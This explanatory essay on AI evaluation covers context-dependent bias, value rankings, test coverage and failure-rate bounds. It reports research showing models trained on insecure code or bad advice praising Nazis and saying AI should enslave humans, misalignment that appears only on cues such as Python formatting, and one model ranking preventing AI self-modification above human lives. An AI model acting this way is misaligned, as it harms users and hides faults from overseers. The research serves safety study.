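In a study first posted in 2024, Lum and colleagues call such tests "trick tests" and compare one with three more realistic tasks. They used 40 occupations, half with mostly women and half with mostly men. For the trick test, they gave each model an unfinished sentence such as "carpenter is" and added up the probabilities it assigned to eleven male words, such as "he" or "boy", as the next word. They did the same for eleven female words, then rescaled the two sums to add up to 1.

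For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have the occupation, short profiles of imaginary customers for product designers, and simple paragraphs for people learning English. Here the probabilities have to come from counting how many of the texts are about men and how many about women. Write *m*ₒ for the male share for occupation *o*, *f*ₒ for the female share, and *O* for the number of occupations. Two of the three measures are

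neutrality = (1/*O*) Σ |*m*ₒ − *f*ₒ|

skew = (1/*O*) Σ (*m*ₒ − *f*ₒ)

Neutrality is zero for a perfectly balanced model and, despite its name, rises with imbalance in either direction. Skew is positive if the model favours men overall. Stereotype is the average, across occupations, of the share that matches the occupation's real majority gender minus the share that does not.

The measures can rank models differently. If one model makes nine out of ten carpenters men and nine out of ten nurses women, its scores across the two occupations are 0.8 for neutrality, 0 for skew and 0.8 for stereotype. If a second model makes seven out of ten of both men, it scores 0.4 for neutrality, 0.4 for skew and 0 for stereotype. The second model is less biased on neutrality and stereotype but more biased on skew. Anyone looking for the least biased model therefore has to choose a measure before choosing a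 use.

Lum and colleagues applied the same measure of bias to an abstract test and to realistic tasks. Across nine models, they found no significant correlation between the two. Picking the model that looked least biased on the abstract test was no better than picking at random. Results on the realistic tasks were also largely uncorrelated with each other, so a model's bias in bedtime stories was no better a guide to its bias in language exercises than its abstract test result was.

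Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, because a correlation across nine points has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. Counting also adds noise that the abstract test does not have. If an evaluator generates 30 stories per occupation, a model that decides each child's sex by a coin toss will still get a neutrality score of about 0.14. The study covers only one type of bias, and it uses old models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4. The study gives a publisher good reason not to rely on an abstract test, but it does not establish that biases in different uses are unrelated.

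### The same choice in five writing tasks

An experimenter can avoid the small-sample problem by keeping the model and the question the same and changing only the task around them. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) did this with more than 1.2 million choices from five models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had to choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task (the "neutral context"). A line at the top of the prompt set the task, and a line after the options repeated it. The study let the models reason at some length before answering and presented each pair in both orders.

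In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were objective (democracy and life expectancy). Trhlik and colleagues compared every pair of contexts for each model and trait, and found significant differences in 37% of the 300 comparisons, where chance would produce about 5%. The share was 40% for subjective traits and 31% for objective ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and Llama-3.1-8B was the least, with 15.

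Rewording the question had much less effect than changing the writing context. On Llama-3.3-70B, writing context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, paraphrases in 10%, and changes in temperature, the setting that controls randomness, in 5%. The difference matters because earlier researchers had mostly checked rewording. Kerche and colleagues, for example, found that GPT-4o-mini consistently favoured rich Western countries and treated this as an inherent feature of such models. Trhlik and colleagues found that all five models they tested moved towards poorer countries when writing a video blog and towards richer ones in the neutral context. An auditor who used only bare questions would have found each model near the pro-Western end of its range.

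The second experiment concerned values. The models chose between 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven regions of the world, sums of money, the rescue of a hundred dogs, a nuclear war, and an AI's escape from being shut down. Trhlik and colleagues turned the choices into numbers with a Thurstone model, which gives each outcome an average utility *μ* and a noise level *σ*. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of choosing outcome A over outcome B is

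P(A over B) = Φ((*μ*_A − *μ*_B) / √(*σ*_A² + *σ*_B²))

If the square root is 1 and A's utility is one unit above B's, the model chooses A 84% of the time. Fixing the utility of "no change" at zero makes utilities comparable between contexts.

The overall ranking of outcomes was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts, and the least stable categories included human life, animals and the AI's own survival. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video blog and for none in the other contexts.

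Exchange rates between outcomes moved more. The ratio *μ*_A/*μ*_B is how many units of B the model treats as worth one of A, for instance how many deaths in one region equal one death in another. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. This somewhat overstates the effect of context, because it compares the extremes of five noisy estimates. The ratio typically shifted by a factor of 1.55 between two contexts, which is still a large change when the outcomes are deaths.

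It is less clear that the models' values changed. A person who ghostwrites a video blog and a newspaper column will express different opinions in each and may hold neither. Trhlik and colleagues say they did not separate a shift in the model's preferences from a shift in its guess about what the user expects. This distinction makes no difference to someone reading the article. But a single mechanism that adjusts to its audience could produce all of these results, so they are not evidence that the model contains five separate sets of values.

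The effect may also be smaller in ordinary writing than in forced choices. Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write 2,500 texts each and scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The models' ranking changed with context, but the median difference was only 0.3 percentage points.

### Speaking instead of typing

In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how assistants respond to a distressed person who has been hurt in a fight. They wrote one account of about 120 words in which the speaker has been injured but does not say how badly. They presented it to Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok by voice and by text in the consumer apps, and through the API, which other companies' software uses to reach a model. They collected 30 responses from each model in each condition, 360 in all, and recorded whether each response contained any of five protective elements.

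All four assistants told the user to get medical care in 30 out of 30 responses by text and through the API. By voice, the figure was 25 for Claude, 25 for Gemini, 21 for GPT and 10 for Grok. A drop from 30 to 25 is on the border of what chance could produce, but Grok's drop is far larger than that. Shorter answers explain only part of the pattern. GPT's typical reply was 113 words by voice and 118 by text, yet nine of its 30 voice replies left out the advice.

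The largest difference was in whether the assistant asked if the user was safe or hurt. No model did so in any API response. By voice, the models asked between 4 and 22 times out of 30, and by text between 0 and 28. An integrator who has seen an assistant check on users in the consumer app might build a product in which it never does.

The study compares different products more than it compares one model across contexts. For Gemini, GPT and Grok, the API version was a different model from the one in the app. Claude Sonnet 5 is the most informative case because it appeared in all three conditions. It asked about safety 22 times by voice, 23 times by text and never through the API. But its API does not accept audio, so in that condition it received a transcript with measurements of the recording. The study also used only one story, in one language. The results can't show how much of the difference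 came from the model, hidden instructions in the app or the form of the input. They show that testing an app is a poor substitute for testing a product built through the API.

### When the safe action becomes dangerous

A disposition that is safe in one situation can also carry over to another where it does harm. Suppose an agent that manages a company's servers notices a program writing a lot of data when a backup is due. Waiting for a human to look is sensible, but if the program turns out to be encrypting the company's files for ransom, waiting becomes dangerous.

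Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested twelve models on 351 pairs of this kind. Each pair consists of a multiple-choice safety question and the same question with an added update that makes a different answer right. Their main measure is the share of originally safe choices that the model keeps after the update:

persistence = P(original choice after the update | safe choice before it)

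Persistence averaged 32.4% on the safety questions and 15.1% on questions about everyday common sense with similar updates, and it was higher on safety for every model. On questions about dividing scarce resources, an ordinary safety score would have barely distinguished the twelve models, because all of them chose the safe action more than 90% of the time before the update. Their persistence afterwards ranged from 13.7% for Qwen3-32B to 90.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

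This is also the clearest case of a gap between ability and disposition. Choi and Kwon asked three of the models to predict the result of the original action after the update. In 84.7% of the cases where a model had stuck to that action, it correctly predicted the harm, so the models mostly had the knowledge to choose differently.

Some of the persistence may be reasonable caution, since an attacker might also claim that the usual precaution is now dangerous. When Choi and Kwon told seven models that the update was unverified, average persistence rose from 25.0% to 44.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 17.2% to 78.1%. Telling them that it was verified lowered the average only slightly, to 22.5%. Persistence was low in a separate set of 24 scenarios, where the updates came from sensors and monitoring software. The tendency to stick with the usual precaution is therefore fairly general, but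 its strength depends on the apparent source of the update. Another language model wrote the updates, though people checked a sample, and the tested models could only choose from fixed answers.

### Medical advice in Hausa

Language is another part of the deployment context that testers often hold fixed. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers in northern Nigeria and the Sahel, where many people have no doctor nearby and the internet is unreliable. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote twelve questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa, and put them to six models. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop treatment, which Nigerian guidelines forbid. Five of the models were small enough to run on a local computer, including two with extra medical training, and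 the sixth was a leading commercial model from Google. Two Hausa speakers scored the 128 responses from −1 for harmful to 2 for correct.

The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The commercial model fell from 2.00 to 1.75 and gave no answer that the raters judged harmful. Neither model with medical training kept its advantage in Hausa. One of these medical models timed out on most of the Hausa questions. A small general-purpose model answered many of the Hausa questions in Swahili.

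Most of this looks like a loss of ability rather than caution. A model that answers a Hausa prompt in Swahili can barely use Hausa. The disposition that matters here is how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. Some of the small models gave fluent, confident and wrong advice, which a tester who counted only refusals would have missed.

The sample is small, and the raters had no clinical qualifications. They agreed well on correctness but poorly on harm, because they disagreed on whether a gibberish reply to an emergency counts as harmful. The share of harmful Hausa answers from the small models was 38% on the original labels and 25% after the researchers settled on a rule. The study tested only one commercial model, and some calls to it failed, so the results can't show that leading models in general are safe in Hausa. But the gap between English and Hausa in the small models is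 too large for these limitations to explain.

### When narrow training changes conduct elsewhere

The evidence so far suggests that a tester should treat each context separately, but fine-tuning experiments suggest that behaviour can carry over from one context to another. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) revisited a finding they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for new requests more than 80% of the time.

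The modified GPT-4o also behaved differently in conversations unrelated to code. It asserted that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave violent advice in reply to harmless questions. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning roughly that they were harmful or hostile in ways its developer did not intend. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% with GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Betley and colleagues call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

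Their control experiments rule out some simple explanations. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so further training on code is not enough to cause it. The effect also did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. The insecure code was the same with or without such a reason, so Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. Models they trained to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad change either.

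Other training data have similar effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports broad misalignment after training on incorrect advice in several fields, and slightly more when the errors were subtle than when they were obvious. Betley and colleagues also describe experiments in which training on bad medical, financial or sports advice led to misaligned answers in up to 40% of cases. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that researchers have found similar internal patterns linked to misalignment in separately fine-tuned models, which would be consistent with a single mechanism affecting many uses.

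If a separate mechanism produced a model's conduct in each use, training it on code should not have changed its advice about marriage. The finding is therefore strong evidence that some dispositions have a common source. It is weaker evidence about how models behave before such fine-tuning, because experimenters caused the change. Even on questions chosen to bring the behaviour out, only 20% of answers were misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in entirely different ways, so an integrator cannot tell from the rate alone what to look for.

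### Misalignment that appears only on cue

Betley and colleagues had already noticed that misaligned answers became more common when they asked the model to format its replies as Python code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this dependence more closely by mixing harmful training data with ordinary data, as would probably happen in a real training run. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which one fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish.

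On the usual test questions, the resulting model gave no misaligned answers. But when the user said "I feel bored on a fishing trip" instead of "on a road trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When the user asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 4.3% were misaligned, compared with none when that phrase was left out. The misaligned answers were not limited to poisonous recipes, so the model had learned something broader than giving harmful cooking advice, but they appeared only in conversations with some connection to the sea.

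Insecure code gave larger numbers. Dubiński and colleagues mixed it with helpful chat answers and tested the models with and without an instruction to format every reply as Python text.

| Share of insecure code in the training mix | GPT-4o, standard test | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, standard test | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
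| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Developers would have similar trouble repairing the damage afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good conduct. The models could then pass the standard test and still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code. The further training removed most of the misconduct from unrelated conversations, but it made the rest harder to find, much as a model's ability to recognise a test would.

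These results fit both the evidence that behaviour carries over between uses and the evidence that it doesn't. The harmful training taught the model a general way of behaving, and the ordinary data taught it when not to behave that way. A model can therefore use the same mechanism across many uses but switch it on or off depending on context. A tester who sees a model behave differently in two uses cannot tell from this alone whether the mechanisms differ or the same one is switched on in one use and off in the other.

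### Close choices and lopsided ones

The dispositions that seem to carry over between uses are mostly coarse. The models rank saving a life above receiving money in nearly every writing task, they tend to stick with a cautious action, and training on harmful answers alone can affect them in almost every use. Sympathy was also fairly consistent, appearing in every response for nine of the twelve combinations of assistant and interface that Lee and colleagues tested. But the sex the models give a character, the country they prefer, the dollar value they place on a life and their habit of asking whether someone is safe all vary with the use.

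The way the tests work may explain part of this division. In a Thurstone model with a noise term of 1, suppose a change of context shifts the difference in utility between two options by half a unit. If the options were tied, the AI model goes from choosing one of them 50% of the time to choosing it 69% of the time. If they were three units apart, the same shift against the preferred option lowers its share from 99.9% to 99.4%, which few tests could detect. A stable answer to an easy question therefore doesn't show that context has no influence. To measure how much a new use changes a model's conduct, testers should ask about close choices, which make up most of hiring.

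How useful a test result is also depends on whether the model passes or fails. If a fine-tuned model praises Nazis when asked about dinner guests, every firm that uses it has reason to worry, whatever its product. But a pass on the same test gives little reassurance to a firm whose prompts resemble the harmful training data. With gender bias, even a bad result may not carry over to other uses. A publisher worried that the model makes too many carpenters male has to count them in its own stories, and an employer has to check its own shortlists.

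## Choosing which uses to test

A developer with hundreds of millions of users, or a company that wants one model for all its departments, has to pick some uses to test and hope that the results also hold for the rest. A publisher that uses a model only for bedtime stories doesn't have this problem, because it knows what to test.

Pollsters solve a similar problem. They define a *population*, such as all the voters in a country, and obtain a *sampling frame*, a list from which they can draw voters at random. Then they weight the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its size. For a general-purpose model the population is its downstream uses, and the overall score is

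*S* = Σ *w*ᵤ*s*ᵤ

where *s*ᵤ is the model's score in use *u*, *w*ᵤ is the weight of that use, and the weights add up to 1. An electoral roll settles who the voters are, and each of them counts once. Nobody keeps a roll of uses, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a request for a recipe should count as much as a question about a child's fever.

### A grid of scenarios and measures

In the early 2020s developers largely chose their own tests, so buyers could seldom compare two models. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), gathered the published results for 30 models. On average, a model had results for only 17.9% of HELM's 16 central scenarios. The original papers on Google's T5 and on an early Anthropic model had no dataset in common.

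Their remedy was a grid. Each row is a *scenario*, which combines a task, a domain and a language, such as judging whether an English film review is favourable. Each column is one of seven kinds of measure:

- accuracy
- calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right)
- robustness (whether it copes with typing errors and similar changes)
- fairness (whether it does as well when, for example, the dialect changes)
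- bias in what it writes
- toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful output
- efficiency

Liang and colleagues could measure 98 of the 112 cells in their table of sixteen rows and seven columns. The extra columns were useful. For example, one model from Microsoft and NVIDIA had the third-best accuracy on questions about stories, at 72.6%, but its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the text contained small changes.

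Liang and colleagues then ran all 30 models under the same conditions, which raised the average share of core scenarios each model had been tested on from 17.9% to 96.0%. Running the core scenarios and 26 more specialised ones took 4,939 runs, about $38,000 in fees to the developers of commercial models, and 19,500 hours of processor time for the open models.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) chose its 16 scenarios for coverage, value to users and feasibility. Nine were question answering, and all 16 were in English. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), HELM ranked models by combining their scores on all the scenarios. If every scenario counts equally, question answering gets 56% of the weight, although nobody had found that it made up that share of use.

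HELM was meant to grow, and at first it did. One early update covered 37 models and the next added seven. But the full suite is expensive to run, and many researchers now use a lighter edition, HELM-lite. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes it as having ten scenarios instead of 42, with one test each for medicine, law and translation. The original scores are now of historical interest, but the grid is still a good way to see what an evaluator has left out.

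### The "everything" objection

A year before HELM, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no collection of datasets can measure general ability. The title comes from a Sesame Street book about a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots, a room for things that can tickle you, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

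Raji and colleagues complained that general benchmarks are equally arbitrary. GLUE, then a leading test of "general language understanding", began with an informal survey in which its developers collected 30 proposals from colleagues. They dropped those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement, which left eight or nine tasks. Raji and colleagues did not think that more tasks would help, just as more rooms would not complete the museum. They wanted researchers to use benchmarks only for concrete, well-defined tasks, and to study broader behaviour by other means, such as analysing errors or writing test items systematically.

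A finite test can still represent a very large population. A poll of a thousand people can estimate the views of millions of voters because the pollster draws respondents at random from a list of all voters. GLUE's tasks were not drawn from any such list, so its scores do not support conclusions about language in general. The objection therefore applies more to how evaluators choose tasks than to the idea of a broad test.

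In HELM, Liang and colleagues accepted that they could not test everything. They first set out the range of scenarios and measures, then stated which parts they had not covered, including neglected English dialects and measures of trustworthiness. This is useful, because a speaker of one of those dialects can at least learn that the scores do not cover her. But a ranking computed from the tested parts does not show these gaps, and buyers tend to see the ranking. Researchers also drew up the list when there was little mass use to learn from, since HELM appeared in the same month as ChatGPT.

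### Drawing the list from real conversations

Developers now have records of what people ask for, but the conversations are private. *Clio* (2024) describes how Anthropic analyses millions of conversations with its Claude models without having people read them. A language model summarises what each user wanted and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries into clusters and deletes those with few conversations or users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. Finally, a language model grades each remaining cluster's description from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy. The result is a list of uses and their shares of the conversations, which is close to what a pollster would want when drawing a sample.

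Anthropic (2026) published such figures in the June edition of its Economic Index. Of conversations in its chat and Cowork products, 17% produced an explanation, 15% a document or report and 11% guidance. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. The technology site The Decoder reported that the ten most common tasks accounted for 19% of traffic on Claude.ai in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. A test of all ten would have left out about four fifths of that traffic.

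OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that its users most often want practical guidance, help with writing, and information. Images and other media made up 7.8% of messages worldwide, and more than a tenth in Brazil and Colombia. The newest release, *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026. It covers only accounts managed by individuals, excluding enterprise customers and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use.

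That gap makes trends hard to interpret. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that the work share of messages on consumer accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. People may have been using ChatGPT less for work, or they may have moved that work to other products. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) suggests that people are probably moving technical tasks to other products.

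The timing of a sample also affects the list. Personal use of Claude rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American tax filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic's March edition drew on a single week in February, so an evaluator relying on it could easily have given tax advice too little weight. The June edition samples continuously.

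Even with a perfect record of how a model is used, evaluators must decide whether to count people, conversations or text. Managers are 23% of the people who answered Anthropic's survey of Claude users, but management tasks are only 4% of sessions, since managers also use Claude for other things. If evaluators counted text instead of conversations, building one app would count as much as about fifteen explanations. Among work conversations, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) as the median conversation, and an explanation takes about a fifth as many.

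### What benchmarks cover and what people do

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared benchmarks with jobs rather than with conversations. They took 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks in all, and had a language model match a sample of the tasks to O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and work activities. Human checkers agreed with about 90% of the matches.

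Most of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, a field that accounts for 7.6% of American employment by Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues' count and 4% by Anthropic's. Management had 1.4% of the tasks and law had 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Wang and colleagues say this is because programming tasks are easy to specify and grade.

The mismatch looks smaller when benchmarks are compared with actual use instead of employment. Computing and mathematics account for roughly 30% of Claude usage, so a benchmark full of programming is closer to what Claude's users do than to what Americans do for a living. Usage records are the better guide to how a model performs for its present users, while employment figures are more useful for anticipating work it might take on next. *JobBench* (2026) instead uses a list of the work that experts say they most want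 to hand over.

Adding more tasks of the same kind does little to widen the range of work a benchmark covers. WebShop's 12,251 shopping tasks cover 12.2% of the work activities in O*NET, while GDPval's 220 tasks, which come from many professions, cover 58.5%.

Estimates of coverage also depend heavily on who matches the benchmarks to activities. In the study by Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the benchmarks together cover 35 of the 41 activities (85.4%). *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sorted 452 public benchmarks into the same 41 activities and found at least one benchmark for only 24 of them.

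Even that may overstate the coverage, because the benchmarks listed for a type of work may not resemble it. The table lists 21 benchmarks under "Assisting and Caring for Others", but 14 are versions or offshoots of two exam-style tests, MMLU and MMMU. Only two, HealthBench and its harder edition, have health in their names. One of the two benchmarks listed under developing objectives and strategies is the American bar exam.

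Some common uses have no test. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) looked at six and found that existing benchmark measures did not capture two of them, reviewing someone's work and structuring data. Language is another gap in testing. HELM's core scenarios were all in English, but more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly write in another language, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

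### What usage counts leave out

Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is about what to do after a child swallows a cleaning product. A sample of a million conversations would contain about ten of these. A privacy cut-off of 50 removes rare uses however high their stakes, so this one would be left off the published list or merged into a broad cluster such as household advice. A service that handles a billion conversations would still have 10,000 of them, and a wrong answer to any one could kill a child.

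Groups with little traffic are easy to miss for the same reason. OpenAI leaves users under 18 out of its figures on growth and the range of tasks, and its comparison of the fastest-growing languages includes only those with at least a million active users. Traffic can also be low because the model works badly. A Hausa speaker who asks about tuberculosis and gets an answer in Swahili will probably not come back. Hausa then counts for little in a traffic-weighted score because the model fails in it, so the failure barely affects the result.

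Other people never appear in the records because they are not users. When an employer screens applications with a product built on a model, the applicants don't send the model any messages. OpenAI's data on individual accounts would not show the screening either, because it happens in the employer's software.

A list based on past use leaves out new uses. Multimedia became ChatGPT's fastest-growing use after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, and a list made in March would have given it too little weight. Individual users also try more kinds of task over time. Six months after signing up, they have tried twice as many of OpenAI's 53 task categories as they had after four weeks. A developer can partly prepare for new uses by adding some from lists of occupations, or from experts who know what a new feature makes possible.

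Records of use are a good source of test cases for ordinary requests, but not for other uses. An evaluator can draw most of the test from these records and reserve part of it for uses that specialists choose because a mistake would be serious. Evaluators need to search deliberately for failures that are too rare to appear in any sample.

### Weights that change the winner

The choice of weights can decide which model gets the higher overall score. Suppose model A scores 90 on coding, 60 on medical advice and 80 on writing, while model B scores 80, 80 and 75. If 60% of requests are for code, 10% for medical advice and 30% for writing, an evaluator who weights each use by its share of requests will rank A first, by 84 to 78.5. Another evaluator, who weights each use by how serious a mistake would be, might give medical advice half the total weight, and would then rank B first.

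| | Coding | Medical advice | Writing | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic weights | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 84 | 78.5 |
| Severity weights | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 70 | 79 |

If each score is the percentage of requests a model handles correctly, A makes 160 mistakes in 1,000 requests and B makes 215. But 40 of A's mistakes are in medical advice, compared with 20 of B's.

The severity weights depend on a debatable judgement about how much harm a typical mistake does in each use. Each use's share of traffic is multiplied by that harm, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. For example, if coding makes up 60% of traffic, writing 30% and medical questions 10%, and a writing mistake is twice as bad as a coding mistake and a medical mistake 18 times as bad, the products are 0.6 for coding, 0.6 for writing and 1.8 for medical questions. These rescale to weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

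Nobody can defend the number 18 with much confidence, but this comparison doesn't need a precise figure. If the other two figures stay the same, B comes out ahead whenever a medical mistake is more than 4.5 times as bad as a coding mistake. A hospital and a software company can each judge whether it is. If the winner changes within the range of values that reasonable people would accept, the evaluator should report that the overall comparison is undecided.

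An average may also be the wrong summary. Raji and colleagues quote the researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but that deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat requires 99% or more. A buyer could require a score of at least 75 for medical advice, which would rule out A however well it codes. Or the buyer could use B for medical questions and A for everything else, and would then not need to pick an overall winner.

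A use's share of the test questions can differ from its weight in the average. If an evaluator divides 1,000 questions in proportion to traffic, medical advice gets 100, and A's score of 60 has a standard error of 4.9 points. With 600 medical questions, the standard error falls to 2.0 points, and the evaluator can still give medical advice a weight of 0.1 when calculating the average.

### Which harms developers and outsiders measure

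Evaluators choose the columns of the grid as well as the rows. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined evaluations of seven kinds of social impact in 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. They scored the detail of each evaluation from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for one that a reader could properly understand. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

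This comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. Reuel and colleagues found the outside sources by searching for evaluations of these impacts, so outsiders who tested nothing were left out, while developers who tested nothing scored zero. The scores measure how fully a report describes an evaluation, so a bad test described in detail can still score well.

The pattern across the seven impacts is more informative. The table gives figures for two developers from the first version of the study (November 2025). The detail scores are for the developers' own reports. An outside source that covers several models can contribute several evaluations.

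| Social impact | OpenAI's own detail (0–3) | Outside evaluations of OpenAI's models | Meta's own detail (0–3) | Outside evaluations of Meta's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 1.29 | 263 | 1.75 | 205 |
| Bias | 1.47 | 103 | 1.50 | 84 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 1.18 | 76 | 0.75 | 59 |
| Privacy | 0.47 | 31 | 0.50 | 32 |
| Financial cost | 0.24 | 33 | 1.00 | 20 |
| Environmental cost | 0.29 | 12 | 2.75 | 30 |
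| Data and moderation labour | 0.24 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

Outsiders concentrate on what they can test by prompting a model, especially hateful or violent content. Prompting cannot reveal how much electricity the training used or how much the people who labelled the data earned. Only the developer knows, and only 8.06% of developers' reports mention data and moderation labour.

Developers also report less about some impacts than they used to. Meta's reporting on bias scored 3 for its first two Llama models and 1 for Llama 4. An employee of a commercial developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This was one of only ten interviews, but the remark fits the decline in environmental reporting after 2023, since developers had already shown they could report environmental impacts.

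Outside evaluators also leave gaps, because they tend to test well-known models. In that first version, Reuel and colleagues counted 1,566 evaluations of models from North American developers and four of models from South and Central Asia.

### Depth in a single use

A broad suite has room for only a few questions per use. HELM-lite represents all of medicine with one set of exam questions, while real medical requests range from drug doses to letters for an insurer. A *domain suite* covers one field in depth, but its makers still have to choose which uses to sample within that field.

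In computing, *TerminalWorld* (2026) tests agents on real jobs in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. An earlier benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, tests the same kind of work with challenges that experts selected. Models that scored between 57.0% and 82.7% on Terminal-Bench scored only 49.0% to 62.5% on TerminalWorld's verified tasks, and the two sets of scores were weakly correlated (0.20). Kimi K2.6, an open model, scored a middling 66.7% on Terminal-Bench but beat GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on TerminalWorld, with about 57%.

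The true correlation is probably higher than 0.20. The comparison covers fairly strong models whose scores lie close together, which lowers the correlation. It also relies on officially reported Terminal-Bench scores, so differences in set-up may explain some of the changes in ranking. Still, a company that chose its agent by the better-known test could well have chosen wrongly, even though both tests cover the same subject.

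Few fields have a suite that matches the work this closely, but useful questions may exist in benchmarks labelled for other subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that 65.1% of the English test items it examined fell outside their benchmark's advertised subject. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that takes a plain description of a use and finds matching items in more than 20 suites. The tool can also reveal gaps, such as a poetry benchmark with no haiku.

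If the search finds nothing, somebody has to write the test. In *TaskEval*, Widanapathiranage, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tried to automate part of this work for software teams. Their program takes a description of the task and a sample input, proposes likely errors, and builds checks and a screen on which people can correct the output. One of their two trials came from work with a materials scientist who wanted the numbers behind published charts. The program redraws each chart from the numbers the model extracted and puts it next to the original, so that missing points are easy to see. The redrawn chart matched the extracted numbers in 28 of 30 cases, so people also need to check the redrawing. The materials scientist has to decide how many missing points are too many.

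## Finding failures that are rare or that nobody thought to test

A model can pass 10,000 tests in a row and still have a serious fault, because a failure that occurs once in 50,000 uses would probably not turn up. Suppose the true failure rate is *p* and the *n* tests are independent. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

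(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n* the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true rate were higher, a clean record would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at a billion uses a day | Failures a year at 2,000 decisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60 million | 120 |
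| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 | 0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 | 0.006 |

A run of 10,000 tests without a failure puts the upper bound at less than one failure a year for an employer whose screening tool makes 2,000 decisions a year, but at 300,000 failures a day for a developer whose model handles a billion requests a day.

If the developer has to spread 10,000 tests over 200 uses, each use gets 50, which bounds its failure rate at only about 6%. A model that fails one time in twenty in a particular use would still pass all 50 of its tests 8% of the time. The bound of 0.03% holds for the average over the 200 uses, but the model could meet it while failing 6% of the time in one use and never in the other 199. Bounding the failure rate at 0.03% in every use would take two million tests.

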